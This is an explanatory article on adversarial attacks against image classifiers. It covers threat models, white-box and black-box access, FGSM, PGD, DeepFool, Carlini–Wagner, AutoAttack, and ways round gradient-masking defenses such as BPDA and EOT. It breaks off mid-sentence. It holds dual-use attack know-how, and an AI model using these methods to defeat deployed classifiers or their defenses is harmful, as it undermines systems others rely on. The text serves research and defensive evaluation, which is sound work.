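# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models with and without internal access, and errors from noise, class overlap and distribution shift

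## What an attack is, what an attacker may know, and other sources of error

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes its output wrong. The best-known cases involve image classification. A classifier may label nearly every photograph in its test set correctly, then mislabel one after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. How an attacker builds such an input depends on what the attacker can see. Some attackers can read the model's internals, some can only send it inputs and see its outputs, and some work entirely on a substitute model.

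Models also make errors when nobody is attacking them. Camera sensors add random noise, members of two classes can look alike, and the data a model is used on may differ from its training data. Research on attacks mostly leaves out these errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes failures that arise outside adversarial use. A survey of twenty years of work, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), excludes natural noise and shifts in the data. So neither work settles whether protection against an attacker also helps against noise, or whether protection against noise helps against an attacker.

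The field is older than deep learning. In 2004, Dalvi et al. showed that slight changes to a spam message could get it past a linear filter, and Lowd and Meek followed with "good word" attacks on statistical filters. According to Vassilev et al., Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. independently found in 2013 that gradient optimization is an effective way to produce inputs that fool a model. Szegedy et al. did this for deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Several recent surveys date the field to 2014, which Tekeste et al. call a misconception.

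### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier is a function from an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) to one number per class. These raw scores are the *logits*. Write z_k(x) for the logit of class k. A formula called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which practitioners read as probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The predicted label, h(x), is the class with the highest logit and therefore the highest probability. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the label is "cat".

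The *loss* measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y(x), which in this example is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and 2.32 if it shows a fox. A *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behavior, to adjust them and reduce the loss. An attacker who has the parameters can keep them fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input to find which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

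The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Developers estimate a model's accuracy using a *held-out test set*, which consists of labeled examples not used in training. This estimate covers typical inputs but doesn't show how close they are to the boundary, which is what matters most to an attacker.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

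‖δ‖ ≤ ε and h(x + δ) ≠ y,

while y is still the correct label. The change δ is the perturbation, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of δ, and two norms dominate the literature:

- The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²).

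A common budget for images is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files usually store each color value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change all the values at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

An L2 budget works differently, because all the changes draw on one allowance. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by half its full range, or change all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. A perturbation that uses the whole of the 8/255 allowance at every value has an L2 length of about 1.74. A figure for ε is therefore meaningless without its norm, and two robustness results under different norms do not compare directly. (Some attacks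 use a further measure, L0, which counts how many values change and ignores by how much.)

Attacks also differ in which error the attacker wants. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance. For example, someone who wants a face-recognition system to miss him needs only an untargeted attack, but passing as a specific colleague requires a targeted one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted attack is never easier at a given budget, and with only two classes the two kinds are the same.

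### The threat model

A claim that a model "resists attack" is meaningless without a description of the attack. This description, called a *threat model*, must cover the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the system.

Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals by the usual divisions of computer security: making a system unavailable, extracting private information from it, or making it produce wrong outputs, which they call an integrity violation. Adversarial examples belong to the last group. Their use is called *evasion*, in which the attacker controls only the inputs to a trained model. The taxonomy separates this from *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment.

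The simplest way to specify the permitted changes is with a norm and a budget. This suits images because pixel values are nearly continuous, and a person still sees the original object when ε is small enough. It suits text and programs poorly. A word can't be raised by 3 percent the way a pixel value can, and an edit that gets a malicious program past a detector is useless if the program no longer runs. Even for images, a small norm is only one possible rule. Sharif and colleagues misled face recognition with printed, patterned eyeglass frames, and Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs. These changes were easy to see, but they were limited to certain places and had to survive changes of angle or lighting.

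Tekeste and colleagues add the attacker's resources to the list: how many queries and how much computation the attacker can use. For an attacker who relies on queries, these limits can matter as much as ε.

### Levels of access

In NIST's definitions of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers into three groups by what they know. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (the layout of the model's computations) and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and may be able to query the model but knows nothing else about how its developers trained it. A *gray-box* attacker's knowledge falls between the two. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, have the parameters but not the training data, or have data from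 the same distribution as the training set and know which features the model uses.

Read literally, this makes an attacker who downloads a model's parameters a gray-box attacker whenever the developer has kept the training data private. Few people who work on evasion would use the term that way, and the taxonomy's own section on white-box evasion requires knowledge of only the architecture and the parameters. The narrower usage makes more sense for adversarial examples, since an attacker needs only those two to compute a gradient. The training data matter much more for attacks on privacy.

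The black-box group also needs to be split, because an interface that returns confidence scores reveals far more than one that returns only a label. The levels of access, from most to least, are roughly as follows.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | White-box | Exact gradients |
| Part of the picture, such as the architecture or similar data | Gray-box | A closer imitation of the target |
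| Queries that return confidence scores | Black-box, score-based | Estimates of the gradient from changes in the scores |
| Queries that return only the predicted class | Black-box, label-only (also "decision-based") | A search along the decision boundary |
| No queries | Black-box, transfer | An attack computed on a substitute model, then tried on the target |

Most of this order follows from logic. An attacker with the parameters can run the model and read its scores, and an attacker with the scores can see which class came top, so each can do everything the next one down can do. Partial knowledge does not fit into the order as neatly. An attacker who knows the architecture may still be unable to query the deployed model, and only experiments can show whether that attacker does better or worse than one who doesn't know the architecture but can make a thousand queries.

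According to Vassilev and colleagues, white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are mainly used to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defenses. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, because these need only the interface that ordinary users have. A white-box result is thus mainly evidence about the model, while a black-box result is more informative about the service around it, including what it returns and how many queries it allows. The white-box definition also includes *adaptive* attacks, whose designers know which defense is in use and plan around it.

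These definitions may change. On November 9, 2026, NIST released an initial public draft of a successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by December 18. The abstract of the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which again has Vassilev and Oprea among its co-authors, still lists attacker knowledge as one of the dimensions of the taxonomy. The accompanying bulletin (NIST, 2026) describes a focus on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions, and a new index of attacks on them. Neither text mentions a change to the white-box, gray-box and black-box definitions, but an abstract and a press bulletin would probably omit such a detail. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the older edition used "AI". This does not indicate new definitions, because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that wording, according to Biometric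 Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The March 2025 text remains the settled version until NIST finalizes the draft.

### Four error rates

Noise, shifted data and attackers all raise a model's error rate, and their differences are easiest to see in formulas. Let D be the distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label, and let P stand for probability.

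- Ordinary error: P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) from D.
- Error under random noise: P[h(x + η) ≠ y], with (x, y) from D and η a random disturbance that is independent of both.
- Error under a shifted distribution: P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) from some other distribution D′.
- Worst-case error within ε: P[there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that h(x + δ) ≠ y], with (x, y) from D.

A held-out test set from D estimates the ordinary error. The noise formula averages over disturbances, so a rare harmful value of η adds little to the result. The worst-case formula counts an input as an error if even one allowed δ is harmful, however unlikely that δ is to arise by chance. The attacker can always choose δ = 0, so worst-case error is never lower than ordinary error.

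Worst-case error is also much harder to measure. An experimenter can add noise a thousand times and take the average, but nobody can try every δ. Experiments usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If the attack misses a δ within the budget that causes an error, the model looks safer than it is. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real figure for those inputs, and a weak attack leaves that limit far too high. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defenses that researchers tested against weak adversaries and that stronger attacks later broke.

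### One example worked through

A simple example has a single measurement x and two equally likely classes. The measurement follows a normal distribution with mean −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class, and standard deviation 1 in both. The classifier predicts "positive" when x is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. Φ(t) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

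When class overlap is the only source of error, the classifier mislabels a positive input if it falls below 0, one standard deviation under the positive mean. This happens with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9%, and negative inputs are mislabeled at the same rate. The two bell curves cross at 0, so no classifier that sees only x can do better, and 15.9% is the *Bayes error* of this problem.

Suppose we add random normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to every input. Variances add, so each class now has variance 1 + 0.25 and standard deviation 1.118. The error becomes Φ(−1/1.118), or 18.6%.

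*A shifted distribution.* Suppose there is no noise, but both means move up by 0.5, to −0.5 and +1.5, while the boundary stays at 0. The error rate on the negative class rises to Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%, and the rate on the positive class falls to Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. The average is 18.8%.

Now suppose the classes are the original ones and an attacker can move each input by at most ε = 0.5. The attacker pushes positive inputs down and negative inputs up, so a positive input is misclassified whenever it starts below 0.5. This again has probability Φ(−0.5), but now negative inputs are misclassified at the same rate, so the overall error is 30.9%.

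| Source of error | Negative class | Positive class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap alone | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Both means moved by +0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Adversary, ε = 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

The disturbances are of similar size, but the adversary adds 15.0 percentage points to the error, while noise adds 2.7. About a third of the noise draws are larger than 0.5, the adversary's limit, but half of the draws push an input away from the boundary, and some move a misclassified input back to the correct side. The shift affects the negative class exactly as the adversary does, but it moves every input in the same direction, so the error on the positive class falls. The adversary knows each input's label and always picks the harmful direction.

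The remedies differ too. Moving the boundary to +0.5 cancels the shift and brings the error back to 15.9%. No threshold does better than 0 against the noise or the adversary. If the shift doesn't happen, a boundary at +0.5 raises the error on the original data to 18.8% and the error under attack from 30.9% to 32.9%. In this small case, at least, preparing for one source of error makes the model worse against another.

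The example is artificial in a way that matters for the definition of an attack. When the adversary moves a positive input from 0.3 to −0.2, the correct label under the formula is still "positive", even though most inputs that occur naturally at −0.2 are negative and "negative" is the reasonable answer there. By contrast, when a photograph of a cat is altered by 8/255, a person can confirm that it still shows a cat. The example also has only one coordinate, so the adversary can only move the input left or right. In a 32-by-32 color image, the adversary can choose a direction separately for each of the 3,072 values.

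## Attacks that compute the model's gradients

The attacks in this section all use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which an attacker can compute from the model's architecture and parameters. They differ in the problem they use the gradient to solve and in how many times they compute it.

### Two optimization problems

The attacker can fix the budget and look for the most harmful change within it:

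maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. Or the attacker can fix the outcome and look for the smallest change that produces it:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to h(x + δ) ≠ y.

A targeted attack replaces the last condition with h(x + δ) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants. In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is based on the fixed-budget problem and treats earlier attacks as different attempts to solve it. Solving this problem gives robust accuracy at one value of ε. The smallest-change problem usually takes more computation to solve, but it gives a distance for every image. The robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images whose distance is above ε. For large networks, practical attacks find good solutions to these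 problems without proving that better ones don't exist, so the distances and robust accuracies they measure are upper limits on the true values.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The forward pass computes a network's loss from the input, layer by layer, and stores each layer's output. The backward pass, called backpropagation, starts at the loss and applies the chain rule one layer at a time to find how fast the loss changes with each stored value. Training can stop at the first layer's weights, but an attacker continues one step further, to the input. This section measures computation in *gradient evaluations*, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass.

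The backward pass starts with the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit z_k, which is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. In the earlier example, where softmax gave cat, dog and fox the probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the derivatives for a picture of a cat are −0.34, 0.24 and 0.10. Lowering the cat logit and raising the other two would therefore increase the loss, and the rest of the backward pass computes how to change the pixels to do this. If the model instead gives "cat" a probability of 0.999999, all three derivatives are about a millionth or less in size. The gradient still has a direction, but it is tiny, and if the model is even more confident, the computer may round it to zero.

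### The fast gradient sign method

In 2013, Szegedy et al. tackled the smallest-change problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, but it was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds per image on one network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 color images in ten classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single step.

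Their method treats the loss as a straight line near x. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i.

Under an L∞ budget the attacker can set each δ_i separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. The sum is largest when every δ_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε:

δ = ε · sign(g).

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM. It raises the approximated loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under an L2 budget, the best step is g scaled to length ε. A targeted version computes the loss for the target label and changes the input to lower it.

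Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs (a 32-by-32 color image) that computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and predicts "positive" when the score is above 0. Every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and some positive image has a score of 1.5. To lower the score, the attacker reduces each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and increases each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Assuming no value runs into 0 or 1, the score falls by

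3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 = 1.93,

which takes it from 1.5 to −0.43 and flips the label. No single value matters much, since each contributes about 0.0006 to the drop. The smallest sufficient budget is 1.5 / (3,072 × 0.02) = 0.0244, or about 6.2/255. An image file stores whole steps, so in practice the attacker needs 7. The L2 length of the smallest change is 1.35, which means that an L2 budget of 0.5 would leave this label intact.

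For a linear model, the straight-line approximation is exact and FGSM is the best possible L∞ attack. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is a quarter of the brightness range, but MNIST images are nearly black and white, and people can still read the digits. At the same budget, a network with hidden layers mislabeled 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but this budget isn't comparable with 8/255 because preprocessing had rescaled the pixels.

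FGSM computes the gradient once and changes every input value by a chosen amount, ε, even when a smaller change would be enough. Increasing ε does not always make the attack much more effective. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM produced error rates of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs, for every ε from 2 to 32 (presumably on a 0–255 pixel scale). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise found that on some datasets even a very large ε left some images correctly classified.

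The weakness of FGSM's single step is clearer in targeted attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran FGSM on an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target classes and searched for any ε that worked. The attack reached the target class on 2% of images, while a version that took many small steps reached it on 99%.

### Projected gradient descent

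The gradient at x describes how the loss changes near x, and a full step of size ε may go too far for it to remain accurate. Suppose that changing one value by δ pixel steps changes the loss by 6δ − δ², and that δ can be at most 8. The slope at δ = 0 is +6, so FGSM moves to δ = 8, where the loss is 16 lower than at the start. An attacker who moves 2 at a time and recomputes the slope after each move goes to 2, then to 4, then back to 2. At both points the loss is 8 higher than at the start, compared with a maximum increase of 9 at δ = 3.

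*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) applies this idea to all the values at once. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows.

1. Draw a random starting change, with each δ_i between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and take a small step: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), where α is the step size.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set: clip every δ_i to the range from −ε to ε, then clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
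4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any run produces an error.

The attack increases the loss, and "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed. The random start and the restarts reduce the chance that every run ends at the same poor local maximum. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test.

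The table shows how their results on MNIST changed as the attacker did more work. The network had gone through adversarial training, a defense that trains the model on attacked images. Its accuracy without an attack was 98.8%. The attacker's budget was 0.3.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
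| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The gap was larger on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 87.3% without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 10 percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many points, far apart, but their final losses were almost the same. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. A handful of images from two small datasets is weak evidence for such a general claim, and restarts noticeably improved their own attack results on MNIST. Theory has established less than they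 conjectured. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that this kind of search reaches a local maximum, which need not be the highest one, in a reasonable number of steps. Their proof covers only a two-layer network with a quadratic loss.

PGD still defeats ordinary networks. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) measured 5% accuracy under PGD for a conventionally trained six-layer network on CIFAR-10. The same architecture kept 56% accuracy when they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for guessing labels correctly. The 56% overstates the new network's robustness, because adversarial examples computed on a conventionally trained network also fooled it, so harmful changes existed that PGD had failed to find. PGD depends on gradients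 that stay useful from one step to the next, and the new network's gradients were small and changed direction erratically, which is a case of gradient masking. Six layers is small for an image model in 2026, so neither figure is strong evidence about large models.

### DeepFool

PGD needs a budget before it can start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool for the smallest-change problem, where no budget is necessary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the answer is a formula. The L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂, and the shortest path to it is the change

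r = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w.

For the weights and score in the example above, this gives the length of 1.35. The L∞ distance is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁, which gives 6.2/255 again.

A network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point it computes the gradient of every logit and treats each logit as linear. It then estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class k as

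|z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖₂,

where y is the class the model originally predicted. The algorithm moves to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, and if the label hasn't changed it recomputes the gradients and moves again. At the end it enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure that the point lies just across the boundary.

DeepFool typically took fewer than three rounds. Each round needs a gradient for every class, so attacking an image from a ten-class dataset takes around 20 gradient evaluations. A model with 1,000 classes needs far more per round unless the attacker considers only the most likely classes. On a 2015 laptop, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds for an image on one CIFAR-10 network, and FGSM took 0.18 seconds.

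The perturbations were much smaller than FGSM's, averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 norm on that network, against 12% for FGSM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which is an L∞ method and had to use one ε for all the images, large enough to fool the model on 90% of them. In the L∞ norm, FGSM's perturbations were three times as large, compared with about five times in L2.

DeepFool moves an image just over the nearest class boundary it finds, so it cannot target a chosen class. It is also greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change. Carlini and Wagner soon found smaller changes on their CIFAR-10 network, with an average L2 distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool.

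### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack is targeted. It handles the two demands on δ, that it be small and that it produce class t, by adding them together:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

The function f is the margin by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's logit. For a picture with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and with fox as the target, f is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. It falls to 0 when fox's logit equals the highest of the others. If κ is 0, f stops falling there, and the optimizer can then reduce only the size of δ. If κ is positive, f can keep falling until fox leads by κ, which produces more confident errors.

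The researchers compared seven versions of f, and this margin between logits worked best. The constant c has to balance the size of the change against the success of the attack throughout the search, which is impossible with some of the alternatives. For one of them, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A constant large enough to get the search moving is far too large later on, when the size of the change no longer affects the search. Margins between logits vary much more evenly.

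Valid pixel values pose a separate difficulty. Clipping the image after every step, as PGD does, interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing the altered image as

x + δ = ½ (tanh(u) + 1)

and searching over u. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any u gives values between 0 and 1.

The attack runs a binary search for the smallest c that works, because too small a value makes the attack fail and too large a value changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 iterations for each with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for every coordinate. This comes to 200,000 gradient evaluations per image, although in 92% of cases 1,000 iterations came within 5% of the best result. Later work often uses far fewer. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized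 Ensembles* (2022) describes 9 search steps and 50 iterations as common settings, which comes to at most 450 evaluations. A failed attack at those settings is much weaker evidence that a model is robust than a failed attack at the original settings.

In the original experiments, the attack reached its target on every image, even when the target was the hardest class to reach. A companion L∞ attack on ImageNet needed an average change of 0.004, or one step out of 255, to cause any misclassification. The averages for chosen targets were slightly higher, at 0.006 for a random class and 0.01 for the least likely one, although Carlini and Wagner wrote that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to obtain any desired label.

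The attack returns a small change that may exceed a given ε, so researchers testing at a fixed budget have to discard the results that are too large. PGD always stays within the budget, and it can use the margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues tried this on their defended CIFAR-10 network and obtained 46.8% accuracy with 30 steps, almost the same as the 45.8% that cross-entropy gave with 20. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) extends this idea by treating each attack as a combination of interchangeable parts, such as a loss, an optimizer and a rule for restarts.

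### AutoAttack

With so many interchangeable parts, the person testing a model has many choices to make, and a bad choice makes the model look robust. The tester has often designed the defense too, and so has little incentive to tune the attack well. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) removed these choices by introducing AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model, dataset and norm.

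Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. In the one-value example above, steps of 2 alternate between 2 and 4 forever, but a step of 1 from either point reaches the peak at 3.

The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, which works poorly on a model with very large logits. If all the logits of the cat picture grow a hundredfold, to 200, 100 and 10, the label is the same, but the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by only about e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the gradient all but disappears. The other version uses the *difference of logits ratio*, which in its untargeted form is

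DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture it equals −(2.0 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 0.1), or −0.53, before and after the hundredfold increase. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and runs it against nine target classes in turn.

The third gradient attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change and also runs against nine targets. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and moves to it, but it also pulls each new point back toward the original image. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), a version of FAB without this pull, essentially an improved DeepFool, did worse with the same number of restarts on a defended MNIST network. FAB restarts from a point half as far from the original image as the best adversarial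 example so far. The fourth attack in the suite, Square Attack, uses only queries.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks helps because those with similar overall success rates often succeed on different images. The standard version runs 100 iterations per gradient attack and target, so an image on which all the gradient attacks fail requires about 1,900 evaluations, roughly as many as the most thorough PGD test in the table above. Because the settings are fixed, testing a defense that randomizes its output or hides its gradients in some new way requires an adaptive attack.

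In 2026, Zou and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with the cross-entropy version of APGD. Accuracy under attack was 24.87% for conventional training combined with adversarial training, and 36.27% for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training. This attack is only one of those in AutoAttack, so accuracy under the full suite, for the same images and budget, could be lower but not higher. These figures aren't comparable with the 45.8% from 2017 because the networks and training procedures differ.

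### Whether linearity explains adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. If a linear model has n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, a change of ε at every input can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with n while ε stays the same, so many invisible changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Deep networks behave in much the same way, they argued, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train.

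The arithmetic is right, but the number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Take the 3,072-input classifier, with b = 0, and enlarge its images to 64 by 64 by turning each pixel into a block of four identical ones. There are now 12,288 inputs. If the new weights are also ±0.02, a sign step of 8/255 shifts the score by 7.71 instead of 1.93. The original score has grown fourfold as well, from 1.5 to 6.0, and the smallest sufficient budget is still 6.2/255. What makes the classifier fragile is that its score is small compared with ‖w‖₁. On the unaltered image most of the positive and negative contributions cancel, as they would under random noise, whereas the attacker lines up all 3,072 of them. Linearity says nothing about why training should produce weights like that. (One later answer is that models rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that small changes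 can reverse.)

Decent evidence suggests that networks are close to linear along the paths attackers use. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of an MNIST network along the FGSM direction and saw nearly straight lines, with the wrong label persisting over a wide range of ε. Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found correlations above 0.9 with a straight line. A correlation of 0.9 is a loose standard for linearity, since it leaves almost a fifth of the variance unexplained.

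*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the sharpest criticism of the linear explanation. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction showed significantly more nonlinearity than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The results do rule out exact linearity, but FGSM needs only a gradient that stays roughly the same over the step. Counting regions doesn't measure the error of the straight-line approximation, because a path can cross many boundaries without its slope changing much at any of them.

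The gap between FGSM and PGD is a better test of the linear account, because PGD's extra steps would gain nothing on a linear model. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, they lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues also found that as the budget grew, harmful changes matched the gradient at the original image less closely, and some pointed partly against it. For small budgets, they often found the loss linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD. The linear account is therefore a fair approximation only near the original image.

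It also predicts *universal perturbations*, single changes that cause errors on many different images. In the linear classifier, the best change depends only on the weights, so one pattern at 8/255 flips every positive image with a score below 1.93. Deep networks have such patterns too. A common way to find one is to go through a set of images and, whenever the current pattern doesn't fool the model, add the smallest further change that does, then project the total back into the budget. This takes at least one gradient evaluation for each image on which the pattern doesn't yet work, usually over several passes through the set, but afterwards the attacker can apply the pattern to new images without further computation. A pattern that has to work on every image can't be more effective than the best change for each image at the same budget. The existence of universal patterns suggests that the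 harmful directions for different images overlap, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected.

The linear explanation does not distinguish between the existence of adversarial examples and the ease of computing them. A smooth, nearly linear loss makes them easy to compute, but they can exist without one. In the reinforcement-learning experiment by Zou and colleagues, the network had erratic gradients that were of little use to PGD, yet adversarial examples from another model still fooled it.

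## Defenses that hide gradients and attacks adapted to them

A white-box attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the budget or because the search missed one. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Misses are common because a defense can make the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary, an effect called *gradient masking*. Multiplying every logit by a hundred does this, as in the cat picture example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense's design can cause gradient masking and proposes a way for attacks to overcome each.

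### Three ways to lose the gradient, and how attackers recover it

Some defenses contain a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defense rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. Attackers get around this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding changes an image only slightly, so the identity function works as the replacement. For a classifier f and a preprocessing step g with g(x) ≈ x, the attacker computes the gradient of f at g(x) and uses it as if it were the gradient at x.

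In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, this recovers the signs of all the weights. The attacker then moves each value by 8 steps. If the values lie evenly between the multiples of 16, about half of them round to the next multiple and the rest round to the same one as before. The average shift after rounding is still 8 steps, so the score falls by about 1.93, as it did without the defense.

The smooth function should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became useless against one defense and many times weaker against another, presumably because they were then attacking a model that differed from the real one.

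Useless gradients can also arise by accident. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a defense whose code computed log(exp(y)). This equals y mathematically, but computing it made the gradients numerically unstable. They broke the defense by removing the operation.

Other defenses add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The remedy, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), is to attack the average loss over the random draws r:

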